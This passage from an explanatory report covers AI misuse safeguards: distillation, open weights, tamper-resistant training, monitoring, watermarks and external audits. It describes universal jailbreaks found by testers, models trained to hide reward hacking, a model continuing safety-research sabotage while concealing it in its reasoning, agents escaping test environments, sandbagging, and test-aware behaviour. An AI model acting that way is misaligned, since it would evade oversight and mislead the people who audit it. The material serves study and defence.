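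The provider also needs to test the fine-tuned model. It can send the same harmful requests to the original and fine-tuned models and compare how often each refuses. It should also include harmless requests to check for new false refusals. A short test can miss a moderate problem. If the fine-tuned model answers 2% of harmful requests, a test with 100 independent requests has a 13% chance of finding no failures. Increasing the number to about 150 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one.

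If the model fails, the provider can mix refusals and safe answers into the customer's data and train again, or decline to offer the model. It can also keep filtering the fine-tuned model's inputs and outputs. The filters do not depend on the model refusing harmful requests, so fine-tuning through a service is much safer than fine-tuning downloaded weights.

### Copying a model through its outputs

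To copy a model by distillation, a rival sends it many questions, collects the answers and trains another model to give similar ones. If the answers include the chain of thought, the copy can also learn how the original works through a problem. The copy usually learns best what the questions covered, so a rival who wants a model that is good at programming will ask mostly about programming.

Generating a million answers of 1,000 tokens each, or a billion tokens in total, would cost less than $5,000 in computing at RAND's 2024 estimate of running costs, although a customer would pay more. The text takes up only about 4 gigabytes, which could be sent over a 1-megabit-per-second connection in about nine hours. A limit that delays the theft of a terabyte by three months therefore does little to prevent distillation.

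A distilled copy of a model may have the original's abilities without its safeguards. A rival can delete every refusal from the collected answers before training, and training on those answers does not copy the original service's filters. Distillation is therefore a safety problem as well as a commercial one, at least when the original has dangerous abilities.

Developers can make copying slower and less effective. At level 3, RAND recommends limiting the number of requests from each login. A rival can respond by opening 2,000 accounts and sending 500 questions from each, no more than a busy programmer might send. The provider then has to look for links between accounts, such as shared payment details or questions that follow the same template. RAND also warns that someone who steals an employee's login might be able to reset the counters that enforce the limits.

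Hiding a model's token probabilities and full chain of thought gives a rival trying to copy the model less to learn from. Hidden reasoning can still leak, as Xint showed when it found a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process. Anthropic also sends some suspected distillation requests to a weaker model, which makes the answers less useful to the rival. None of these measures can stop copying completely, because rivals can train on the same answers that make the model useful to customers.

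### The case for open weights

Open-weight models let people study, adapt and run AI without a developer's permission. A hospital can keep patient records on its own machines, and a university can examine a model's activations or repeat an experiment on exactly the same version. Bengio and colleagues note that developers of closed models often adopt techniques and safety practices from open ones.

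*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) argues that openness can improve safety. The paper came out of a Mozilla and Columbia University meeting of more than 45 researchers and practitioners. Outsiders can look for faults that the developer missed, and communities can adapt safeguards to their own languages and cultures. If a company runs its own copy, the developer also cannot suddenly change the model and make the company's safety tests out of date.

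François and colleagues compare this with the long debate over publishing security software that both defenders and attackers can use. They cite the American cybersecurity agency CISA, which reports that security experts generally believe the benefits to defenders outweigh the harm, partly because attackers often get such tools anyway.

The comparison with open software is weaker for a model with dangerous abilities. Software users install a corrected version because they want the flaw fixed, but a person who downloaded a model to misuse it has no reason to install a safer one. François and colleagues also stress that safety depends on the whole system more than on the model alone. That is a good reason to develop open filters and other tools, but it means that a model downloaded without them lacks much of its protection.

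### The case against release

The main objection to releasing a model's weights is that release is permanent. If a developer discovers a dangerous ability after a month, it can tighten the filters on a hosted service, but it can't delete the copies that people have downloaded, and it has no logs of how they use them. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. They also cite analyses that found many open-weight models fine-tuned for harmful tasks or to disable their safeguards.

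How much risk a developer adds by releasing a model's weights depends on what people can already get. The release may add little risk if an equally capable model is available to download, but the developer has much more reason to wait if its model would be the first that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, so keeping one model closed may only delay public access to its abilities. That delay can still be useful if governments and companies use it to prepare.

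The two sides agree more than the public argument suggests. In July 2026, American officials were reportedly considering a ban on companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, and many technology companies signed a letter in support of open weights. Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, wrote in *Our position on open-weights models* that the company had never advocated such a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear was that authoritarian governments would build more powerful models than the United States, and he pointed out that such models would be dangerous whether or not anyone published the weights.

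The remaining disagreement is largely about which capabilities are dangerous enough to justify keeping a model closed, and who should decide. A developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot recall them once they are public, so it makes sense to ask for stronger evidence of safety before releasing a very capable model than a small one.

### Training that resists tampering

Open release would be much less risky if a model could keep its safeguards after someone altered the weights. Tamper-resistant training is meant to make this possible. The developer makes a temporary copy of the model, fine-tunes it on harmful material as an attacker would, and measures how well it performs harmful tasks. An algorithm then adjusts the original weights to make the same attack less effective. Ordinary training continues alongside this so that the model stays useful.

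In simplified form, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise

L_useful(θ) − λ · L_harmful(A(θ))

Here L measures error, A(θ) is the model after the simulated attack, and λ is a positive number that sets how much resistance to the attack counts. The developer wants the model to make few errors on useful tasks and many on harmful ones, even after the attack. In practice, the second term needs an upper limit, or the algorithm could keep increasing the errors on harmful tasks even if everything else got worse.

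A developer training a model to resist tampering can simulate only some attacks, for a limited number of steps, while a real attacker can choose other data or train for longer. An attacker with enough data and computing power could in principle teach the model the missing ability from scratch, so resistance can at best increase the data and computing power that tampering requires.

Bengio and colleagues consider the technical protections for open-weight models immature. People with the skill to fine-tune a model can often reverse both unlearning and direct changes to how it represents harmful concepts. Filtering the training data looks more robust, but it too fails when an attacker supplies the missing information. For now, a developer considering release should assume that someone will remove the model's refusals, and should test how dangerous it is without them.

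## Watching use after release and responding to harm

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own machines can watch how people use the model after release. Testers before release can try only the misuse they think of, which is less varied than what millions of customers try. Release also gives the developer its first real figures on how often people attempt a particular kind of misuse. Bengio and colleagues note that logs and incident reports provide data on how common AI incidents are and what form they take, which helps in managing later risks. Unlike filters, which act during a conversation, this monitoring mostly leads to action afterwards.

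### From an automated flag to a decision

Suppose a chatbot service uses software to check for unusual accounts every night. The software flags an account that has requested 400 hotel reviews in a week, each in the voice of a different guest. No single request looked harmful, and the model answered them all.

A human reviewer opens the flagged conversations and first looks for an innocent explanation. A company that builds software to detect fake reviews might need 400 examples. But this customer named real hotels and asked how to make the reviews look unconnected, so the reviewer concludes the reviews are fakes. The service sends a warning, in case the customer did not know the rule. When the requests continue, it closes the account and checks for other accounts with the same payment card.

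The reviewer also passes the case to the team that maintains the safeguards, which retrains the classifier to recognise fake reviews and repeats its older tests to check that nothing else has broken. If the fault lies in the model and no filter can contain it, the developer can withdraw the model or restore the previous version. OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o in April 2025 after an update made the model flatter its users.

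Reviewers' time limits how many flags a service can check. In the earlier example of 10 million conversations, the filter flagged about 5,100, nearly all of them harmless. Reviewing these at ten minutes each would take about 850 hours, a full day's work for more than 100 people. A service therefore has to rank flags by severity and leave clear cases, such as spam, to software.

The hardest decision is when to tell the police. In February 2026, an attacker whom OpenAI had banned from ChatGPT carried out a deadly shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (McQue, 2026) reports that, according to court filings, OpenAI did not alert the authorities despite internal warnings. *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (MobileSyrup, 2026) describes a *Mother Jones* investigation,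 which reported that ChatGPT gave the attacker tips on avoiding another ban. If these reports are right, the ban did not remove the danger. Reporting every violent message would overwhelm the police with fiction and jokes, so a developer needs a threshold for reporting, but any threshold will miss some people who go on to do harm.

### What many conversations reveal together

People can hide misuse by dividing it into harmless-looking pieces. Digital Watch's *OpenAI cracks down on misuse of ChatGPT by foreign threat actors* describes a Russian-speaking group that used ChatGPT to improve malicious software. The group used each account once and then abandoned it, so a reviewer checking one account would have seen a single request for help with a program. As with distillation, the developer has to look for links between accounts, such as one account continuing code that was started in another.

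A user's other conversations can also show what a request is for. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese prime minister. The same user also had ChatGPT edit status reports, which gave OpenAI evidence of a much wider set of covert operations. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another group that used ChatGPT to polish its work reports, which revealed its concerns about operational security.

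Several weak signs can together be strong evidence. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to a covert campaign, and each of several signs is 20 times as common among campaign accounts as among others. An account with one sign has only a 0.2% chance of belonging to a campaign. If the signs are independent, three of them multiply the odds by 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 and raise the chance to about 44%. A fourth raises it to 94%.

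In practice, though, the signs are often related. An exiled Iranian journalist might write in Persian, connect through a VPN (which hides a user's location) and ask for help with articles about the war, all for the same innocent reason. Multiplying the odds would then greatly overstate the evidence, so a person should review the conversations before the service closes the account.

### The Russian and Iranian campaigns

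On October 8, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned accounts behind two influence campaigns, a Russian one it calls "Dark Clark" and an Iranian one it calls "Bogus Bylines". Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that both groups connected through VPNs. The VPNs got the Russian operators past OpenAI's block on access from Russia.

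The Russian campaign mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Its operators ran a supposed think tank, the Social Research Center, fronted by an invented woman called Mia Clark. Johnson (2026) writes in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that the operators used ChatGPT for reports that discussed wages, hiring and firing. From these, OpenAI inferred that the group probably controlled the centre rather than just observing it. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to write pitches to editors and polish the journalists' articles, which were mostly about the war between the United States and Iran.

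Outsiders could check some of the campaigns' visible results but not the conversations behind them. The table draws on Johnson and on NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

| What OpenAI reports | What outsiders could confirm |
|---|---|
| Russian operators said they had posed as a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine | The Peruvian outlet *Extra* reported one such event, which does not show who arranged it |
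| The Russian group spread false claims and fake audio in Ecuador and Bolivia | Lupa Media reported on a false video about Ecuador, and Bolivia's government denied a claim about the water supply |
| Russians controlled the think tank, and its local staff did not know | Nothing independent, since the evidence is in ChatGPT conversations |
| Seven invented journalists placed almost 100 articles | NBC News found at least 21 articles by four of them in *Middle East Monitor* |

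The operators' reports to their superiors are useful evidence, but the operators had a reason to exaggerate. NPR reports that OpenAI found the Russian operators taking credit for events they had not caused. OpenAI did not attribute the Russian campaign to a particular agency and could not identify who ran the Iranian one, which resembled a service for hire.

Outside checks have supported parts of OpenAI's other work. OpenAI had recently exposed a Russian operation that seemed to centre on the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts. The institute's website listed at least three current and former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. None of them had heard of the institute, according to the Council's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*.

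OpenAI rated the Russian campaign 5 and the Iranian one 4 on a six-point scale. Johnson says few campaigns score above 2. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI tech and tariffs* defines category one as activity on a single platform with no sign of spread. The high Russian rating partly reflects the school event, which featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. After a Polish news report about the event, a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's supporters from entry. The scale measures how far a claim spreads, and DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, leaves open whether such campaigns change public opinion.

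The bans removed a tool that both groups only partly depended on. Local staff, apparently unaware of the Russian connection, produced most of the think tank's material themselves. *Middle East Monitor* removed the invented authors' pages, but one persona's posts were still on the American site *Daily Kos* when NPR published its story. They were in a section where anyone can post without prior review.

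### Identity checks and rate limits

A ban has little effect if the user can open another account in a minute. A service can make this harder by requiring a phone number, a payment card or an official identity document. But each requirement also excludes some legitimate users, such as people without documents or dissidents who need to stay anonymous. Criminals may use stolen identities, so a verified name does not prove who is using the account.

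A rate limit caps how many requests one account can send in a given period. The automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers described earlier took 660,000 queries. At a limit of 1,000 queries a day, one account would need almost two years, but 660 accounts could finish in a day. If each account cost $1 to set up, the attacker would pay $660 for accounts, twice the $330 the queries cost. Rate limits therefore work much better when new accounts are expensive.

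A service can also limit suspicious attempts instead of all requests, which is less disruptive for customers who make many requests. If each jailbreak attempt has a 7% chance of success and the service closes an account after three failures, an attacker with one account has about a 20% chance of succeeding. With four accounts, the attacker gets up to 12 attempts, and the chance rises to nearly 60%. These figures assume that the service notices every failure.

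### Rewards for reported flaws and incident reports

Developers pay outsiders to report flaws so that they can fix them before attackers use them. Typically, a researcher describes the flaw to the developer privately, staff try to reproduce it, and the payment depends on how serious it is. Anthropic's bounty programme for its first classifiers found a universal jailbreak. The rules should state what researchers may test without legal trouble, and the developer should also test variations of the reported attack. Even a generous programme covers only the flaws people find and choose to report, and someone might earn more by selling a flaw to criminals.

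When an incident occurs, staff first need to contain it, for instance by switching off a tool, and preserve the logs. The developer may then have to inform affected customers, other companies or a regulator, in some places within a legal deadline. An incident report records what happened, which versions of the model and its safeguards were running, who was harmed and what the developer changed.

The developer should also use the report to reconsider its earlier safety claims. If a company has said its filters stop most fraud, a large fraud that got through is evidence against that claim. Bengio and colleagues cite research finding that even leading companies with formal safety frameworks often have no system for connecting real incidents to their safety documents.

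### How a watermark works

Monitoring accounts does not help someone who comes across a suspicious article or picture elsewhere. A watermark is a hidden signal in generated material that a detector can find later.

One well-known method for text uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to select half of the vocabulary as a "green" list before each new token. It then adds a small bonus to the scores of the green tokens, so the model chooses them more often but can still choose any token. The list changes at every step, so a reader sees no obvious pattern.

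The detector needs the key and the text, but not the model. It reconstructs the lists and counts the green tokens. If G of n tokens are green, it calculates

z = (G − n/2) / √(n/4)

The score z is the number of standard deviations by which G, the number of green tokens, exceeds the half expected by chance. If 140 of 200 tokens are green, z is about 5.7, and fewer than one in ten million unmarked texts would score that high. If 14 of 20 tokens are green, the share is the same, but z is only 1.8, and about 6% of unmarked texts would score at least as high. Short texts are therefore hard to identify, as are texts with few possible wordings, such as a list of dates.

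Editing weakens the signal because new words are green only half the time, and each changed word also alters the green list for the next one. If someone paraphrases the 200-token text so that only 50 tokens keep the original 70% share of green, the expected green count falls from 140 to 50 × 0.7 + 150 × 0.5 = 110. About 9% of unmarked texts of that length would contain at least 110 green tokens by chance.

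A developer can watermark images by training two networks together. One makes tiny changes to the pixels, and the other learns to find them after cropping, compression or blurring. Google DeepMind's SynthID marks images, video, audio and text. Its developers intend the mark to survive cropping, compression, filters and screenshots (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining SynthID*). Bengio and colleagues caution that relatively simple processing can remove, degrade or forge watermarks in general.

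A viewer can't see an invisible mark, so its usefulness depends on the detector. In August 2026, Google began letting users remove the visible marks from AI content, though the invisible SynthID mark remains (Bonk, 2026, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*). In October, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that Google's detector labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied that AI had been used. Google then updated the detector. The denials don't prove the label wrong, but it is a poor guide either way because it covers both an invented scene and a slight retouch.

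### Signed records of origin

A provenance record describes a file's origin and edits. The camera or AI service calculates a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If someone alters the file, its hash no longer matches the signed one, unless they used an editing program that adds a new signed entry.

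Such a record can contain much more detail than a watermark, but it is easier to lose. Screenshots do not copy it, and websites may delete it when compressing uploads. A missing record therefore does not show that a picture is fake. Developers can use both methods so that the watermark may remain if the record is lost. These methods do not show whether a claim is true, and they would not have exposed the Russian think tank's human-written articles.

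AI agents create a similar problem, because someone harmed by an agent needs to know which system acted and on whose authority. Bengio and colleagues describe proposals for verifiable digital identities and logs of each agent's actions, but think it is too early to say whether these measures will work at scale.

### What a developer cannot observe

Privacy limits how closely a developer should monitor use. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and legal trouble, and few would want an employee to read those conversations. A developer can protect privacy by letting reviewers read only flagged conversations and by deleting logs quickly. But deleting logs after 30 days would make it much harder to recognise a campaign of misuse that lasts a year.

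The Iranian campaign lasted longer than that. Antoniuk reports that the earliest article OpenAI identified appeared in July 2025 and the latest in October 2026, the month of the announcement. The delay in detection may have been shorter than these 15 months, since the operators may have started using ChatGPT later and OpenAI may have closed some accounts earlier. Still, many readers could have seen the articles before anyone warned them.

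Banned users can return or move to another service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes how an operation, probably Russian, returned and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other video models. The company's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that such activity seldom stays on one platform. Each developer therefore sees only part of an operation. Companies could share information about suspicious accounts, but a person wrongly flagged by one company might then lose access to several services.

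Account monitoring does not cover downloaded models. Bengio and colleagues describe ways to watermark a model's weights, or to tell whether one model was fine-tuned from another. These can help investigators identify the model behind an incident, but not the person who used it. A user who controls the software can also switch off any watermarking step that runs outside the model.

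## How an external audit is carried out

Developers hold most of the evidence about their own safeguards. Outsiders usually cannot see a company's failed tests or its reasons for releasing a model, and they could not read the ChatGPT conversations behind OpenAI's reports on influence campaigns. In an external audit, an independent party examines some of this evidence and publishes a conclusion. How much others can rely on that conclusion depends largely on what the developer let the auditor see.

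### Audits, tests and reviews

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed proposal for such audits. It uses "verification" to mean confirming that a specific claim is true, and "evaluation" to mean measuring or analysing the properties of a system or a company. An audit combines the two and draws on non-public information. Several of the paper's more than 40 authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have a stake in the idea as well as experience of it.

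A capability test measures what a model can do, such as whether it can find security flaws in software, but not whether the service's filters would stop a customer from using that ability. Red-teamers look for weaknesses, and finding one proves it exists, but an unsuccessful search is much weaker evidence that there are none. A developer's own reviewers have the best access, but they work for a company that wants to launch its product. Brundage and colleagues mention pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their checks or approve a release early. An auditor can use all these results but has to judge independently whether they support the developer's claims.

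### The steps of an audit

Suppose a company says that its chatbot's filters stop at least 95% of requests for scam messages, and that its safety team approves every update before launch. The auditor first makes these claims precise enough to check, such as by settling which languages the 95% covers and what record would prove an approval. The standards for judging the claims can come from laws, industry practice and the company's own promises. Brundage and colleagues find that no accepted set of criteria for leading AI systems is detailed enough, so experts still have to fill the gaps. Brundage and colleagues also recommend fixing the questions, measures and pass marks before testing starts, so that nobody can pick a flattering measure afterwards.

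The auditor and the company then agree on the scope, meaning which models, products and risks the audit covers. A finding that is correct for one product can give a misleading picture of the company. For example, the company may run an internal model with wider permissions, or protect its model weights poorly even though its public service is well guarded. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm as an agent with tools. The agents that broke out of OpenAI's and Anthropic's testing environments in 2026 were running internally, so an audit of only the public chatbots would have missed them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to consider the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

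Next, a contract sets out what the auditor may examine and how to protect it. Auditors might read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises or on a monitored laptop. If the company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do. The company should not see the test questions or train models on them. Auditors can add distinctive "canary" text to a test set to help detect later whether a model was trained on it.

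The auditor can now test the filters and interview staff. In the example, the auditor sends 1,000 requests for scam messages, and the filters stop 920, or 92%. The auditor also compares launch dates with approval records for 12 recent updates and finds that two launched before they were approved. An engineer says in an interview that urgent fixes usually skip the check. The auditor must also confirm that the tested version is the one customers use, since a different filter threshold could change the result.

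The company receives a draft before publication and can correct errors. The company shows that ten of the 80 requests its filters let through were harmless, such as a bank's request for examples to use in staff training. The auditor agrees and removes them, which raises the result to 920 out of 990, or 93%, still short of the claim. The company also argues that urgent fixes carry little risk. Because this is an opinion rather than a factual correction, the auditor records the objection and keeps the finding. Brundage and colleagues suggest arbitration for disputes the two sides cannot settle.

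The final report states the scope, any exclusions and the reasons for them, the level of confidence, the conclusions and the reasoning. The company's board and executives receive the full version, and sometimes regulators do too. The public usually gets a summary or a redacted version. Readers particularly need the list of exclusions, because a favourable conclusion does not apply to a model the auditor never examined.

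An audit's conclusion holds only while the conditions behind it stay the same. For example, an audit of Claude Fable 5's biology filters in July 2026 would have been out of date in August, when Anthropic rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier. Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, and lapse or drop to a lower grade when one of them changes materially. Auditors would review slow-changing matters, such as governance, once or twice a year, with extra reviews after a release or a serious incident. They would use software to monitor settings that can change daily. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new audit.

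### What each kind of access can establish

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | That a failure exists, and roughly how often it occurs in the tested situations | Abilities and failures that the tester did not manage to bring out |
| Weights and internal activity | What the model can do without its refusals, and sometimes what its replies conceal | Whether the company runs other, riskier models |
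| Documents and staff | Whether the company follows its procedures and reports its tests fairly | Deliberate concealment, if the company chooses which records to show |

An auditor with black-box access can only send queries, much as a customer can. The developer can still help by raising the query limit, offering several versions of the model or letting the auditor switch filters off. Testing without filters shows how much the service depends on them, which testing only the complete service would not reveal. If the complete service refuses 99 of 100 harmful requests but the model alone refuses only 60, the filters are blocking the other 39.

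A model's chain of thought can contain evidence that its replies lack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, placed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in situations where an AI had already begun to sabotage safety research. According to OpenAI's system card, the model actively continued the sabotage in about 1% of runs. In 76% of those runs, it reasoned about sabotage in its chain of thought but did not disclose it to the user. A tester who saw only the replies could have missed most of these cases.

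Auditors with grey-box access can see part of a system's inner workings, such as the reasoning of its filters. White-box access includes the model's weights and activations. With the weights, an auditor can fine-tune the model to find out what it could do if it were stolen, or look for warning signs in its activations. Developers can also supply a "helpful-only" version, trained to answer requests without the usual refusals, which gives a better estimate of the worst case than a model that keeps declining to answer.

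An auditor needs decision records, incident reports and interviews to find out whether the company left unfavourable tests out of its report or ignored its own release rules, because access to a model, however extensive, cannot show this. Staff may be mistaken, and whoever wrote the documents may have left things out, so the auditor compares the interviews and documents with each other and with a sample of the raw logs.

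Deeper access also creates a security risk, because every auditor with a copy of the weights could leak or lose them. An auditor can often avoid holding a copy by running agreed analyses on the developer's machines. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried a system that uses protected areas of AI chips to keep each side's secrets from the other. Brundage and colleagues note that these trials have so far involved only small systems not in commercial use.

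### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. At higher levels, the auditor checks more directly and relies less on trust. The table gives their cost estimates and dates from January 2026, and they describe the costs as very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | What readers still have to assume | When feasible |
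|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | The company's statements are largely true | Already feasible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; about $1 million or more | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027, with prompt investment |
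| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | Nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks or break well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027, with prompt investment |

At AAL-1, an auditor tests one system and reads a limited set of internal documents. The auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This would not rule out an ability that takes more skill to bring out, or a second system that the company never mentioned.

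At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. The auditor repeats some of the company's tests, interviews staff in several departments and checks whether the company followed its release procedure. This can expose carelessness and selective reporting of favourable results, but probably not a determined fraud, because the company could keep incriminating records out of the sample.

The authors recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They think the most advanced developers should aim to reach AAL-2 soon. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle at these levels, since a $1 million audit would cost little more than 1% of the $78 million reportedly spent on training GPT-4. Sharing secrets and finding enough qualified auditors are probably bigger obstacles.

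At AAL-3, auditors would have access to all of the company's models and could examine any decision. They would also need to know that the company's list included every important model. They could check this through compute accounting, which compares the computing power a company has with the work it reports. Suppose a company has 100,000 AI chips, which provide 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. If its records account for only 65 million, the other 7 million could be idle time, poor bookkeeping or a secret training run. Brundage and colleagues consider reliable compute accounting technically difficult, and the records would need protection against forgery.

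AAL-4 is for situations where a reader must assume that the company will cheat if it can. One example is checking an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China. Auditors would need logs that reveal tampering, chips that can prove what they have been running, surprise inspections and several teams working independently. They might also take sample chips apart to look for hidden changes. Much of this technology does not exist in a usable form. Thiergart and colleagues found that chip makers generally do not promise protection against physical attacks, which is a problem here too because the audited company has physical control of the chips.

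The levels are useful mainly because they make the remaining assumptions explicit. They are still a proposal, and the authors treat the highest two as a research programme. The scheme is designed for companies that keep their weights private, so only part of it applies to open-weight models.

### Experiments with planted objectives

Researchers can test auditing methods by giving a model a hidden flaw and asking people to find it without telling them what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known example, a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues. The model had learned to pursue high scores by exploiting errors in how training rewarded its replies, a behaviour called reward hacking. The researchers had also trained it to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams that investigated found the objective.

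The tools in that experiment included two unusual ways of prompting. In one, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. In the other, it continues raw text outside the chat format. Both can reveal information that a model has learned to withhold only when it answers as an assistant. The experiment showed that auditors can uncover an objective that a model does not disclose when asked. But with only four teams and one model, the effects of access, skill and luck are hard to separate, and nobody can repeat the experiment with people who already know the answer.

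Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent that can start each audit afresh. They built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or trying to make users emotionally attached. They trained half of the models on example conversations and half on documents describing the behaviour. They then trained all of the models not to disclose their hidden behaviours, using a weaker method for some and a stronger one for others.

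The investigating agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model under test, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and set of tools.

| Tool in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Changing the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
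| Transcripts from another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| A helper model starts many replies for the model to finish | 51.6% |
| A helper model sets up many conversations in which the model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The three best tools did not require access to weights or activations, but they did require more access than an ordinary customer gets. For example, Anthropic and Google no longer let customers write the beginning of a reply, so an outside auditor would need special permission to use that method on their models.

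Tools that read or changed the activations helped with some models. These tools raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confessing. One of these models was biased against AI regulation. Over 16 attempts, the agent found the bias once by chatting and eight times with a tool that breaks activations down into recognisable concepts. The tool had picked up concepts related to AI governance, which gave the agent a subject to ask about. Trying to make models more honest backfired because the models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these.

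The hardest models to audit had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training against confessing. Audits of these models succeeded only 22% of the time on average, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that nobody knows which of their models most resembles a future commercial one. Their models may even be too easy to audit, since they got their flaws from brief fine-tuning, which can leave clear traces in the network.

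These rates also overstate how well the agent would do in a real audit, where the auditor does not know in advance that something is wrong and cannot submit ten guesses. Every model in the main comparison had a planted behaviour, so the rates do not show how often the agent would wrongly report a problem in a sound model.

More access matters a lot for some flaws. UK AISI held a similar game to compare ten ways of detecting sandbagging (deliberately doing badly in a test). Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models. That is plausible, because a weak answer looks the same whether the model lacks an ability or is hiding it. Together, the experiments support giving auditors several kinds of access, but they do not show that access to the weights guarantees that auditors will find a flaw. Auditors also have to know how to use their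 access. The *AuditBench* agent did not try the raw-text tool in two thirds of the runs where it had to write the texts itself.

### How UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards

UK AISI's work on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 in 2026 shows how an external audit of safeguards works. Its experts looked for universal jailbreaks to get past OpenAI's protections against cyberattacks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak they found for GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the jailbreak took six hours to develop. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying how well the final version worked.

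For GPT-5.6, UK AISI and OpenAI worked in several rounds. UK AISI reported the jailbreaks it found, OpenAI changed the system, and UK AISI attacked it again. OpenAI gave the testers the exact wording of its policies, the chain of thought of the model that judges suspicious replies, and immediate feedback on how the classifiers had labelled each attempt, none of which an ordinary attacker would have. In an earlier test of biology safeguards, OpenAI had also supplied helpful-only models and unreleased versions of its safeguards, and had switched off some protections so that UK AISI could test the others separately.

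UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. The attacks did not seem to reduce the model's performance on public tests of hacking ability. Some worked throughout long tasks, such as finding a software flaw and writing a program to exploit it. By the July launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks the institute had reported, but the institute expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

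OpenAI published this account itself, and it is credible partly because it is unflattering to the company. OpenAI's own automated search, which used more than 700,000 hours of computing on graphics chips, had found an attack that initially succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks. After further changes, the same attack succeeded on none. This is good evidence that OpenAI had blocked that attack, but it did not show that a skilled tester could no longer find others.

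Another outside test produced a more favourable result. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI reported finding no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000. The results need not conflict, because the tests differed and UK AISI's inside information probably made its search much faster. Such information helps testers find weaknesses before attackers do, but estimating an outsider's costs requires testing under an outsider's conditions.

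The effort testers need to jailbreak a model is often more informative than whether they eventually succeed. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. For certain kinds of malicious request, however, one of two models released six months apart took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) suggests further progress. Four private red-teaming firms, which also had grey-box access, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for both enabling forbidden behaviour and preserving the model's abilities. UK AISI's rounds used different testers, so the improvement may be smaller than the comparison suggests.

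UK AISI's safeguard test was narrower than the audits that Brundage and colleagues propose. It could show that weaknesses existed, but OpenAI still had to decide whether GPT-5.6 was safe enough to release. The company based that decision on an internal report but published only a summary. A full audit would also examine the full report and check whether the decision followed from the evidence and OpenAI's own rules.

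### When a model recognises a test

Auditors want to know how a model behaves in ordinary use, but a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the tests, the auditor will measure a rate of 1%. If it recognises 90%, the auditor will measure 0.2%, a tenth of the true rate.

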